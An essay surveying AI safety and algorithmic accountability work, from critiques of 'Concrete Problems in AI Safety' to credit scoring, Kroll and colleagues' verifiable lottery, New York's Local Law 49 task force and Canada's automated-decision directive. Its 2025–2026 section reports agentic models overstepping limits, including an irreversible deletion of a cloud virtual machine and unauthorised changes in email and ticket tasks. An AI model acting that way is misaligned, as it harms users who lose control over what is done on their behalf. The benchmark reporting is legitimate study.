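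The 2018 paper gives outsiders one role, as inspectors. Leike and colleagues hope that developers will one day produce "safety certificates", such as a score on a secret test or a formal proof, to convince a third party that a system is trustworthy. A regulator could use such a certificate to check whether an agent does what its user wants, but it wouldn't help a debtor who objects to what the user wanted.

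### The list against real incidents

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, asked whether the 2016 list describes how AI systems fail in practice. Both worked on accountability at the AI Now Institute. They matched three of the five problems with real incidents from 2018 or earlier and looked for causes that the list leaves out.

Safe exploration is also a problem for cars that companies improve by driving them on public roads. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot crashed into a truck near Williston, Florida, after the system failed to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Safety researchers had studied how to build machines that people can interrupt. The Tesla's driver could override Autopilot, but he was not prepared to act in time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found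 that he had relied too much on Autopilot and did not understand its limits. It also criticised how Autopilot monitored his attention. After an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the NTSB again looked beyond the software and blamed the company's safety culture.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed private viewing records, and subscribers brought a class action. They had legal grounds to sue because US law protects video records unusually strictly. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise without that law, since it gained from better recommendations. They conclude that the people who control a system sometimes choose its objective knowing that it will harm others. The definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does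 not cover this, because it applies only to results the designer did not intend.

They also point to harms that occur before a system does anything. Companies collect millions of photos of faces to train facial recognition, pay workers badly to label disturbing images, and use large amounts of energy. These harms come from building the model, so even a perfect penalty on the agent's side effects would not reduce them.

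Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented Watson from using patient records, so its recommendations came from medical guidelines and journal articles, which were often too general to help in the clinic. Raji and Dobbe add that lung cancer guidelines changed in 2018 because of a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation, after trials in 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Watson would not have changed its advice based on four cases. The hospital's programme ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients.

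Some of these cases fit better than others. The Tesla's failure to recognise the truck looks more like distributional shift than unsafe exploration. In the 2016 paper, exploration means trying unfamiliar actions in order to learn, and the Tesla was not doing that when it hit the truck. Watson's failure at M. D. Anderson was expensive, but it injured no patients if no doctor used the tool on them. The drug cannot explain why the programme ended, since the article that Raji and Dobbe cite for its closure appeared in 2017. The Netflix case is the strongest, because no problem on the list covers a company that knowingly accepts harm to its customers.

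Raji and Dobbe ask researchers to study mistakes in everyday engineering, check their categories against real cases, and let affected communities help set safety requirements and have "meaningful forms of dissent". This last request is close to due process, because it would give the owner of the vase a say before anyone chose the robot's penalty for breaking it.

The list of problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was not meant as a complete theory of how AI fails. Amodei and colleagues say that methods for limiting side effects would "certainly not be a replacement for extensive testing" or for designers thinking carefully about each system. The technical problems would also remain in a well-run company. Even managers who listen to every complaint cannot list in advance everything a cleaning robot might break, and engineers in a better safety culture would still have to work out how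 to write the objective.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, offer some support for this reply, although they do not address Raji and Dobbe. They reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found much practical work on current systems, which they argue continues older traditions of safety engineering in fields like aviation and medicine. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, but their search terms included "robust", which was bound to bring in a lot of work on noisy data. They also excluded papers whose contributions applied only to a very particular domain, which may have removed some of the case studies that Raji and Dobbe wanted. The review shows that safety research is broad, but not that researchers have learned much from particular failures.

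*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes a wider definition of the field, in which researchers would judge all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits. Work on bias and privacy would then be continuous with work on alignment. This answers the complaint that safety researchers study too narrow a range of problems, but it does not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Raji and Dobbe are right that classifying designers' mistakes cannot assign responsibility to a manager who stopped checking on drivers or a company that profited from a known harm.

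### Side effects in 2025 and 2026

The problems on the list are now easier to study, because language models can carry out office work through software tools. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) gave models access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In one task, GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine and could not undo the deletion.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures something very close to the vase problem. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The changes the user had authorised for each task were listed in advance, and a program checked every change the model made against that list. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a customer, and the model should not also comment on a linked internal ticket.

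The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure needs care because on ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding an email when two emails fit the description, the program automatically counted the goal as met and treated any change made before asking the user as a violation. On tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Rates over all tasks ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, so models that are about equally good at finishing the work can differ greatly in how often they make unauthorised changes.

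When the researchers told three of the models to ask for confirmation, unauthorised changes fell by between 52% and 71%, but the share of completed goals also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. The test depends on someone deciding beforehand what the user has allowed. Three people who had not written the paper reviewed a sample of changes and mostly agreed with the program, but they could not reach a majority on some. The test represents people outside the office only by a label that marks whether a change reached them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether the user authorised a message, but not whether the message harmed the person who received it.

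Researchers and governments still draw up lists of problems. Singapore organised an international meeting in May 2026 that led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Criticism has also continued. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, draws on earlier disasters to argue that better models and more benchmarks alone cannot make AI safe. Its recommendations include senior safety staff, honest reviews after near misses, and incentives for organisations to employ "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong.

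## The automated decision in "Accountable Algorithms" and the big-data papers, 2014–2017

While safety researchers were listing the ways a designer can choose a bad objective, legal scholars were describing the same fault in software that ranks people for jobs and loans. The legal scholars paid more attention to who could complain about the fault and to whom.

### From "big data" to "computer systems"

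Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, wrote about "predictive algorithms" and "scoring systems" that mine Big Data to rate people as borrowers, tenants or employees. Barocas and Selbst changed their terminology between drafts of *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). An early abstract, quoted in a 2014 mathbabe blog post of the same name, was about "data mining processes". Their 2015 abstract opened with "Big data claims to be neutral. It isn't." They dropped those sentences before publication and began with "algorithmic techniques like data mining", but kept "big data" in the title.

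Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, restricted the word "algorithm" to its meaning in computer science. They distinguished the decision policy, the software that implements it and the whole computer system in its social setting, all of which other authors called "algorithms". They objected that Diakopoulos had defined an algorithm as a series of steps and then written that algorithms can have biases, which makes no sense under that definition. Their distinction separates the question of whether an institution's policy is good from the question of whether its software carries out that policy, which other authors had often conflated.

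The terms overlapped in time more than these three works suggest. Citron wrote about "automated decision making systems" in *Technological Due Process* in 2008. Kroll and colleagues used "automated decision systems" in their abstract a year before Reisman and colleagues made it their main term.

### Credit scores

Citron and Pasquale's main case was US credit scores, the three-digit numbers lenders use to predict whether a borrower will repay. They argued that the scores are secret, arbitrary and worse for women and minorities. They cited a study of 500,000 files in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. The bureaus may have held different records on the same person, so the study is stronger evidence that a single score is unreliable than that any one bureau's method is arbitrary.

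The evidence of disparate impact was less direct, because the bureaus kept their formulas secret. Citron and Pasquale cite a lawsuit alleging that Allstate's use of credit scores had discriminated against about five million African-American and Hispanic customers. Allstate settled for several million dollars and let the plaintiffs' experts examine and criticise its future models. The settlement does not establish that Allstate discriminated.

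Scores can also help cause what they predict. A low score makes borrowing more expensive, which makes default more likely. Citron and Pasquale imagine a young woman who cannot find a job after college. Her unemployment lowers the "employability" score that employers check. She takes part-time work in a fast-food restaurant, and her credit score falls without her knowing. Other firms then label her a "non-innovator", and she cannot get a full-time job.

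Citron and Pasquale proposed rights at each stage of this process. Any firm with data on more than 2,000 people would have to let them inspect and correct their records and learn where the data came from. People would normally be able to find out how a firm calculated their scores, and the firm would tell them when it passed a score to someone else. Scoring systems for employment, insurance and health care would need a licence and regular audits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would test credit-scoring systems for bias, with access to the data, the source code and the programmers' notes.

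### A hiring program and its target

Suppose the young woman applies to a call-centre company that uses software to rank applicants. Barocas and Selbst explained how such software can discriminate even when nobody intends it to.

The company first has to decide what the software should predict. It wants good workers, but its personnel files don't record who is a good worker, so it has to choose an outcome they do record, called the *target variable*. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), a set of lecture slides, describes defining this variable as the data miner's task and warns that the right choice is often not obvious.

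The company chooses length of tenure, because the dates are in every file and replacing staff is expensive. Suppose one applicant would stay for three years and resolve 500 calls a month, while another would stay for two years and resolve 600. Each new hire costs the company the equivalent of 1,000 calls in training. If the company fills one post for six years with workers like these, it gets:

- Three-year workers: 72 × 500 − 2 × 1,000 = 34,000 calls.
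- Two-year workers: 72 × 600 − 3 × 1,000 = 40,200 calls.

The software ranks the first applicant higher, although the company would do better with the second even after paying for the extra training.

The choice of target can also hurt women as a group. Kroll and colleagues note that women who leave a job to have children lower the average tenure for all women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the two groups are equally good at the work, but 40 of the men and 20 of the women would stay at least three years. If the software predicts tenure perfectly and the company hires everyone who would stay that long, it hires men at twice the rate of women.

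By Amodei and colleagues' test, tenure is a wrong objective, because the predictions are already correct and more data would not help. As with their bleach-pouring robot, someone rewarded what was easy to measure. The robot's owner bears the loss of the bleach, but much of the harm from the tenure rule falls on women the company never hires.

### Data, inputs and disguise

Other kinds of discrimination come from the *training data*, the past examples software learns from. Software trained on the call-centre managers' earlier hiring decisions would copy the managers' prejudices. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on Barocas and Selbst, mention a hospital that sorted medical school candidates with a program trained on decisions that had disfavoured women and racial minorities. Data can also mislead by covering some groups more heavily than others. From 2004 to 2012, 83% of the people New York police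 stopped under the city's stop-and-frisk programme were black or Hispanic, compared with 52% of residents. An algorithm trained on those stops could send police back to the same groups.

*Feature selection* is the choice of inputs. The company might use gender directly, or it might choose inputs that are much more informative about men's work than women's. If it has hired few women, its records may be unreliable for judging how women perform. Collecting more information can help, unless the new information reflects the same discrimination.

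Deleting gender from the inputs does not remove everything that reveals it. A *proxy* is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic, as a postcode can reveal race. The company's software could infer gender from career breaks or time spent in earlier jobs. These inputs may also be relevant to the work, so the company has a reason to keep them. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, says there is no obvious way to determine how strongly an input must correlate with a protected characteristic before it becomes a concern. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, add that AI systems that cannot use the obvious proxies will find less obvious ones.

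Finally, an employer who wants to avoid hiring women could choose tenure as the target because of its effect on them. This is *masking*, or deliberate discrimination that looks unintentional. The code could be identical to that of an employer who only wanted to save on training. Like the Netflix case, masking falls outside Amodei and colleagues' definition of an accident.

When Kroll, Barocas and colleagues adapted this list in 2017, they left out the target variable. Their version treats tenure as an input that can act as a proxy for gender, which makes the problem look easier to fix than it is. A company can delete an applicant's past tenure from the inputs, but the software will still rank applicants by their predicted tenure.

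Kroll and colleagues also suggest that hiring software should sometimes choose candidates it predicts will do badly, then track their performance. This kind of exploration, also used in reinforcement learning, could correct software that wrongly rates women as weak candidates. But if the company measured performance by tenure, the software would only get better at predicting who stays.

### Why the employer has to answer

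Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers discrimination in employment. A woman rejected for a job can claim disparate treatment, which means intentional discrimination or different formal rules for different groups. She can also claim disparate impact, which does not require proof that the company meant to exclude women. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, observes that discrimination law and data mining both deal with how overall patterns emerge from individual acts.

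The law therefore gives her someone to sue, which the safety literature's category of wrong objectives does not, but she may still lose. An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job, and this company could argue that turnover is expensive. Kroll and colleagues leave open how accurate an algorithm must be, and how carefully an employer must test alternatives, for this defence to succeed. mathbabe said plainly that existing law could not deal with unintentional discrimination by big-data models. Barocas and Selbst thought a solution would require rethinking the meanings of "discrimination" and "fairness".

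The law also makes it risky to correct a target after the results are known. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that an employer needs strong evidence that it would be liable for disparate impact before taking such a race-conscious step. But the Court did not object to designing a test in advance to be fair to all groups. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designing for non-discrimination from the start is the safest course. The call-centre company would be safer replacing tenure as its target before it ranks anyone than throwing out a ranking that favours men.

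In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes a related conflict in which an employer must ignore protected characteristics to avoid disparate treatment but consider them to avoid disparate impact. Cofone proposes modifying the training data instead of blocking those characteristics or leaving the data unchanged.

### Proving that a lottery followed its rule

An institution can also treat people unfairly by announcing one rule and applying another. Kroll and colleagues' main technical proposal addresses this problem, using the US Diversity Visa Lottery as an example. Each year the lottery offers 50,000 permanent resident visas to people from underrepresented countries. The State Department randomly orders the applicants from each region and selects from the top of each list.

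Some applicants suspected that the government favoured certain people, and winners risked reprisals at home from those who believed the visa was a reward for helping the United States. The Department also announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery after programming errors. Publishing the software would not have settled these suspicions, because the program took new random numbers from the operating system each time it ran, so nobody could repeat the draw and get the same winners. The Department could not publish the applications, because applicants wanted privacy.

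Kroll and colleagues' solution uses two tools from cryptography. A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string, computed from a file, that hides the file's contents but lets anyone check later that the owner has not changed them. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. With one, two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without disclosing their wealth.

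The lottery would then work as follows:

1. The Department publishes a commitment to its software long before the draw.
2. It publishes a random value of its own before anyone applies.
3. It publishes a commitment to the data in the applications.
4. A public ceremony produces another random value. The Department combines the two values with something unique to each application, to make a *seed*, the number from which the program calculates all its random choices.
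5. The Department runs the program, announces the winners, and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed data, gives those results.
6. If someone challenges the outcome, a court or auditor can have the Department reveal the software and data, and check that they match the commitments.

The order of these steps matters because it keeps the Department from choosing the seed. In a simplified version, suppose the Department publishes the number 7, the ceremony then draws 5, and the seed is the last digit of their sum, 2. When the Department chose 7, every seed from 0 to 9 was still possible. If it could choose after the ceremony, and knew that a seed of 9 would favour a friend, it would pick 4.

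Each applicant can then check that the Department fixed the rule in advance and applied it to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this *procedural regularity* and trace it to due process. The proof also protects winners, who can use it to show that they won by chance.

### What the proof leaves open

Procedural regularity does not make a rule fair. The call-centre company could hire men at twice the rate of women and still prove to every rejected woman that it had scored her by the same rule as everyone else, using software it had committed to before applications opened.

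Kroll and colleagues show how the company could also certify any property that a second program can check, such as whether a score would stay the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. Software that never receives gender as an input passes this test automatically, even if it relies on career breaks. A company could instead certify that it selects the same share of each group. But Kroll and colleagues point out that a company could meet such a target for interviews by inviting only unqualified members of a minority, and then hire none of them. They leave policymakers to decide which kind of fairness to require.

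The scheme has gaps even in the lottery. The Department could add invented applicants and give their places to its favourites, and Kroll and colleagues say that preventing this requires further techniques from electronic voting. Someone also has to check that the software follows the statute. If a clerk records the wrong country of birth, the proof will still be valid, because it starts from the data the Department committed to. Citron and Pasquale's right to inspect and correct records would be more useful to that applicant.

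### Whether transparency is enough

Kroll and colleagues presented their scheme as an alternative to transparency, which legal scholars commonly thought would solve these problems. Most people cannot read source code, and even experts often fail to predict what a program will do. With machine learning, the code may show how the software learns but not the rule it has learned. Some systems change so often that a disclosure is out of date before anyone has analysed it. Testing has limits too. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general method can determine for every program whether it has a given property. But programmers can design a particular program so that they can prove it has certain properties.

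The two papers also differ on "gaming", where people change their behaviour to get a better result. Kroll and colleagues thought tax cheats would avoid the warning signs if the tax authority published them. Like Amodei and colleagues, they cited Goodhart's law, but in their case the people being scored exploit the measure, while in the cleaning example the robot does. Citron and Pasquale had already argued that the signals behind a credit score are expensive to fake. They conceded that some signals would lose their value if published. If everyone knew that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, for instance, people desperate for a loan might arrange to have four. But they thought the harm of secret scoring outweighed this drawback, and that secrecy kept outsiders from building better systems.

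Citron and Pasquale wanted access to source code, but they also wanted systems to keep a permanent record of the inferences behind each score. They proposed software that would let a borrower see how paying a bill late might change her score. If a firm had a good reason for secrecy, neutral experts could examine the system in confidence. Kroll and colleagues accepted that disclosure can help and wanted courts to be able to open the commitments.

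Which approach is better depends on the complaint. A proof would help someone who suspects that an official fixed the lottery far more than reading the code would. A woman rejected by the call-centre company needs to know that it ranks applicants by tenure to argue that tenure is a bad measure of good work, so a proof that hides the rule would not help her. Legislators soon faced the same question in New York City, where a proposal to make agencies publish source code was abandoned.

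### Harm without a decision about a person

These papers cover harms to people whom institutions score or select, including secret errors, discrimination and favouritism. They mostly hold the deployer responsible, such as the employer under Title VII or the agency that runs a lottery. Citron and Pasquale also make demands of credit bureaus and data brokers, which produce scores for others to use. Kroll and colleagues want designers to build systems that can produce evidence, but they do not recommend a particular liability rule for designers.

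Machines that injure people without deciding anything about them get much less attention. In a March 2016 summary, Kroll and colleagues listed the control of cars, aircraft and home appliances among "mundane" decisions, in contrast to consequential ones such as assigning visas. Citron and Pasquale discussed autonomous weapons mainly as an analogy, to argue that a person should be able to review a score. These writers clearly knew about such machines, and "decision" was broad enough to include them.

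Their remedies are harder to extend. If the call-centre company replaced its staff with software that gave callers dangerous advice, an injured caller would have no score to correct or rejection to appeal. Procedural regularity would not protect her either, because the software might give everyone the same dangerous advice.

Software verification, which was also on Russell and colleagues' research agenda, transfers more easily. Kroll and colleagues report that the aviation industry had adopted it but that it was still rare in health care and the control of cars. They also describe a radiation machine whose software bug led to six accidents and three deaths. Verification could have helped prevent those overdoses, but only if someone had first correctly specified what the machine must never do.

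## New York City and Canada define automated decision systems, 2017–2019

In August 2017, James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, proposed a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and let the public inspect and test the software. Kroll and colleagues thought this kind of transparency inadequate. Vacca was in his last term and had been unable to answer constituents who asked about the results of such systems. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a "shadow report" edited by Rashida Richardson at AI Now, recounts what happened to the bill. A shadow report is a review of a government process by outside groups.

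### From source code to a task force

Two weeks after Vacca introduced the bill, ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm on DNA samples in thousands of criminal cases. Most members of the public who spoke at the committee's October hearing supported the bill. City officials doubted that agencies could carry it out. They also feared that publishing code would weaken the city's security and let people "game" the systems, a concern Kroll and colleagues had raised about tax cheats.

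Later drafts required less. One would have required the mayor to publish a list of the automated decision systems in city agencies, with the purpose of each, and the city to plan how to release technical information about a system or explain why it could not. It would also have created a task force to recommend further rules. By 7 December, negotiators had removed the disclosure duties and kept only the task force. The Council passed the bill by 47 votes to 0 on 11 December, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 in January without Mayor Bill de Blasio's signature.

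The bill's subject had changed along with its demands. The August text covered any "algorithm or any other method of automated processing system of data", while the final law covered automated decision systems. The new term shifts attention from source code to the reasons for a decision and how to appeal it. But the officials' objections better explain why the disclosure duties disappeared, since the intermediate draft, as Richardson describes it, already covered automated decision systems and still required a public list.

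Local Law 49 gave the task force 18 months to make its recommendations. The task force had to propose criteria for choosing which systems to regulate, a way for people to get an explanation of a decision, and a test for disproportionate effects on groups defined by characteristics such as race, age or disability. It also had to recommend a procedure for people harmed by a system, a way to inform the public about each system and, if feasible, a way to archive old systems.

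The procedure for harmed people applied only to systems that disproportionately affected one of the listed groups. If benefits software made the same mistake about every claimant, a task force that did only what the law required would have offered them an explanation but no remedy.

### What counted as a system

Local Law 49 defines automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that are "used to make or assist in making decisions". It mentions machine learning only as an example, so a formula with two inputs can qualify as well as a neural network. The requirement that a system be computerized excludes very little in a modern office. The definition also includes software that only assists officials, even if they are free to ignore its advice, so it is wider than the European rule on solely automated decisions.

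The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) found this definition hard to use. Its final report gives the example of an employee who enters data into a spreadsheet, adds it up with a formula and looks at the total. Read literally, the law might count that spreadsheet, or even an internet search, as an automated decision system.

The members disagreed about whether the definition was too broad. Some wanted to keep it because a narrower one might exclude tools that deserved attention. Others thought the broad definition would distract the city from the tools the law was meant for and make any recommendations impossible to carry out. The members considered other definitions over many months but never agreed on one.

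The law separately defines an "agency automated decision system" as one that an agency uses for decisions about rules, policies or actions "that impact the public". This definition covers only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, which leaves out elected district attorneys. The requirement that decisions affect the public helps somewhat with the spreadsheet problem, because adding up hygiene violations to decide whether to close a restaurant meets it, while adding up the price of printer paper has no obvious public effect. The task force quotes only the general definition when it discusses this problem, although all six subjects in the law concern decisions by city agencies.

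Some spreadsheets also deserve scrutiny, and a law that exempted spreadsheets would not cover them. Richardson's 2022 article on definitions gives the example of a formula in an Excel spreadsheet that Idaho used to cut Medicaid health care benefits by 20% or 30% for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some of these people's health got worse as a result, and a court found the cuts unconstitutional.

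### Priorities instead of a definition

The task force proposed sorting automated decision systems into high, medium and low priority, with a fourth group that would need no special management. It did not propose a new definition. A diagram in its report shows these groups inside the larger set of all computerised systems. A dotted line separates automated decision systems from the rest, because the members could not say exactly where the boundary lay.

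A new central office would write guidelines for agencies to use in identifying their own high-priority systems. The criteria would include whether a system used machine learning or personal information, how complex it was, and how easy it was to explain. They would also include its costs and benefits, the size and permanence of its effects, and whether an employee reviewed its results.

The task force gave no weights for combining these considerations, so one agency could rank Idaho's spreadsheet at the top and another could rank it near the bottom. The spreadsheet used a formula rather than machine learning, and the task force mentions "basic mathematical formulas" as an example of a simple task, but the resulting cuts were large and affected people's health. Some members had wanted more specific criteria, while others thought more detail would suggest a certainty the group did not have.

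### The dispute over examples

The task force's members also disagreed about whether they could see the systems they were supposed to discuss. De Blasio had appointed them in May 2018, and they served without pay. They included Barocas, Whittaker and officials from several agencies. Through the autumn and winter they mostly debated the definition, while members from outside government asked for examples of software the city used.

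At a Council hearing on 4 April 2019, the chairs admitted that the task force had not agreed on a definition and had not reviewed any New York agency's systems. They also said that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems. Two task force members, Barocas and the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich, testified jointly at the hearing. Richardson reports testimony from within the task force that the city was reluctant to share information the members needed to do their job. A week later, AI Now published its own chart of known systems, using news reports and public documents.

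The task force confirms in its report that some members "strongly believed" they needed to see examples. Others worried about privacy, security and trade secrets, and about how to identify examples under such a broad definition. City staff eventually set up a legal review process, and the members saw four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Where the report mentions this review, it names the departments but not the software.

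The two accounts differ more over public involvement. The task force describes two public forums and six smaller sessions across the five boroughs, and says it collected more than 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public. Richardson's contributors say the city never advertised its community meetings on the task force's website. They found publicity for one Queens meeting only at the library and on a council member's Twitter account. They also say public comments at the first forum ended half an hour early without explanation.

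AI Now was not neutral, since it had campaigned on the issue and Whittaker was one of its leaders. Its contributors also wrote the shadow report before they could read the city's recommendations, so the report is better evidence about the process than about the result. But the main complaint is credible, because the city concedes most of it in its own report, and people who have seen only four examples are poorly placed to judge which of a city's systems matter most.

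The task force published its report in November 2019. Some members had wanted the proposed central office to have enforcement powers, but the group did not agree, so the recommendations omitted them. Under many of the recommendations, agencies would act only "where legally permissible" or "where possible", and Local Law 49 did not require anyone to follow them. On the day the report came out, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. A week later, Council Member Peter Koo introduced a bill to require annual reports on agencies' systems, which restored part of what the negotiators had removed in 2017.

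### A definition from each agency

In April 2018, a month before de Blasio appointed the task force, Reisman and colleagues had instead proposed that each agency publish its own definition of an automated decision system. Even agencies that believed they had no such systems would publish one, so that the public could judge whether the definition was reasonable. Agencies could borrow wording that other governments had tested in court.

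This would have meant that no single committee had to find wording that suited both schools and fire stations. Local Law 49's general definition arguably covers the spell-checker an official uses on her meeting notes, since it helps her decide how to spell a word. Under the 2018 proposal, her agency could leave it out. The public could object if the agency also left out a spell-checker that it used to reject job applicants.

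The approach also works for software that assesses places. Reisman and colleagues suggest that a police department's definition could cover tools that "attempt to predict crime trends and recommend the allocation of policing resources". Local Law 49 probably covers such tools too, because its definition requires a decision, but not one about a particular person. But that definition mentions only the software. Under Reisman and colleagues' wider idea of a "system", anyone reviewing patrol software in New York would also have to consider the history of discrimination there, including the stop-and-frisk records that the software might learn from.

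Each agency would then provide the disclosure, assessment, public comment and right to challenge described for Boston's schools. It would also have to plan how outside researchers could examine its systems. Reisman and colleagues modelled the procedure on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies prepare. Those statements have a reputation for making agencies take the environment more seriously, though they have not ended environmental damage.

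The rules would also cover donated software. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its software to the New Orleans police, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After journalists revealed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire. Vendors would also have to give up trade secrecy over information needed for accountability, such as the results of tests for disparate impact.

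An agency that wanted to avoid scrutiny could still define automated decision systems very narrowly. To prevent this, Reisman and colleagues rely on people with the time to read definitions and the money to go to court. New York's experience suggests that such people may be scarce. The task force found that the communities it most wanted to hear from often had more urgent problems than automated decision systems, and were most interested when the discussion concerned a policy they already cared about.

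### Two definitions and a teacher's rating

Richardson's 2022 article takes another approach to the problem of breadth, offering both a broad and a narrow definition. She developed them in workshops with colleagues from several fields, including Whittaker, Raji and Dobbe. Both describe a system's form, its role in government, what it does and what it affects. She avoids terms such as "linear regression", because judges and the public may not understand them, and uses ordinary verbs such as "classifying" and "recommending".

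One of her main examples is software for rating teachers. By 2014, 40 states and the District of Columbia were using, testing or developing systems that linked teachers' ratings to their pupils' test scores. The most common kind is the *value-added model*, which compares pupils' actual scores with their predicted or earlier scores.

Suppose a model predicts that a class will average 70 points on a state test, and the class averages 74. The teacher's score is the difference, 4 points. If the standard deviation, a measure of how widely teachers' scores vary, is 3 points, her score is more than one standard deviation above zero and she is rated effective. The next year the model again predicts 70, but several pupils have trouble at home and the class averages 66. Her score is now −4 and she is rated ineffective, although she may have taught just as well.

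Large swings like this are common. Richardson cites research in which teachers rated effective in one year had a 25% to 59% chance of an ineffective rating the next year. The models can also assess only about 30% to 40% of public school teachers, because many subjects have no large standardised test. In 2016 a New York court ruled that a teacher's rating under such a model was arbitrary. Teachers in Houston asked to examine the software behind their ratings and learned that a private company owned its code.

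The software meets each part of Richardson's narrow definition. It uses computation, usually a regression. It classifies teachers to help officials decide on tenure, pay and dismissal. It affects teachers' job opportunities and their right to due process. Pupils can suffer too, because teachers have a reason to avoid those likely to lower their ratings.

Local Law 49 is less clear about teacher ratings. A rating assists in making a decision, but the law requires an effect on "the public", and teachers are city employees. A lawyer could argue that pupils, or teachers themselves, are part of the public. Richardson's definition avoids this argument because it lists the interests at stake and does not require the affected person to be outside government.

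Her broad definition covers the clerk's spreadsheet, since its list of functions includes "aggregating" and "calculating". Including a system by mistake does little harm in the inquiries and inventories she intends the definition for. She says spam filters can be exempt because nobody uses them to make policy, but accounting software needs a closer look because officials may use it to decide whom to lay off or which schools to close.

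New York's law already had two similar stages. It started with a broad definition, and the task force then had to choose criteria for deciding which systems needed rules. The breadth of the definition was less of an obstacle than the members' limited access to examples, because an inquiry can start with too many systems and narrow them down, but only if its members can find out what the systems do.

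### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019, three days before New York's chairs told the Council that they still had no agreed definition. The Treasury Board, which oversees federal spending and administration, issued the Directive. The Directive's definition, which Richardson quotes, includes "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers" and gives examples of techniques, from rules-based systems to neural nets.

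This definition is at least as broad as New York's, and Richardson criticises both for relying on technical terms. The Directive was easier to apply because it limited the duties in other ways. It covered only administrative decisions about clients, meaning official decisions that affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. A department also had to complete a questionnaire about each system before using it, and the resulting score placed the system at one of four levels. In the 2019 version, the main duties were as follows:

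| Level | Likely effect | Who may decide | Explanation | Expert review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | Software alone | General, for common results | None | No special approval |
| II | Moderate and short-term | Software alone | On request, after a refusal | At least one | No special approval |
| III | High and hard to reverse | A person | With every refusal | At least one | The department's deputy head |
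| IV | Very high and irreversible | A person | With every refusal | Normally at least two | The Treasury Board |

Suppose a federal office that pays disability benefits adopts a spreadsheet like Idaho's. If the formula only decides which of two reminder letters to send, it belongs at Level I. The office can let it run without human involvement and explain it on a web page. If the formula holds back a payment for two weeks because a form is missing, it would probably reach Level II. The office would have to post a notice in plain language, have an expert review the system, and explain the decision to any claimant who asked.

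If the formula cuts a claimant's care budget by a quarter for several years, Level III is more appropriate. An official would have to make the final decision, and the office would have to explain the cut in the letter announcing it. The office would also have to publish a description of how the system works and have a backup plan in case the system failed. If the formula could end care that keeps people alive, it would belong at Level IV, and the office would need the Treasury Board's approval to use it.

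All four cases use a spreadsheet, and only its effect changes. This largely solves New York's spreadsheet problem, because a trivial system brings few duties even though the definition covers it. The Directive also came close to Vacca's original demand by requiring departments to release government-owned source code, with exceptions for cases such as secret data.

The scheme depends heavily on the questionnaire, which the department fills in about its own system. An office that underestimates the harm from a cut could put its spreadsheet at Level II and let it decide alone. Publishing the results, as the Directive required, gives outsiders a chance to notice the mistake, but not the power to stop the system, which Reisman and colleagues wanted them to have.

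Requiring a person to make the final decision may also achieve less than it seems to. Richardson describes *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's advice despite evidence that the system is faulty. This is more likely when a task is complex and officials are inexperienced or overworked. A benefits officer with hundreds of files could approve every cut the spreadsheet recommends, and the office would still satisfy the rule.

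### Harms, remedies and responsibility

These documents draw attention to many harms to individuals, including lost benefits, unfair ratings, discrimination and unexplained decisions. They can also describe physical danger. Richardson cites Joe Flood's book *The Fires*, about a computer model that the New York City Fire Department used to choose which fire companies to close. The closures were not supposed to lengthen response times, but according to Flood they led to mass fires that killed and displaced thousands of people. The model's advice fits Local Law 49's definition, and a safety researcher could call the same failure an accident.

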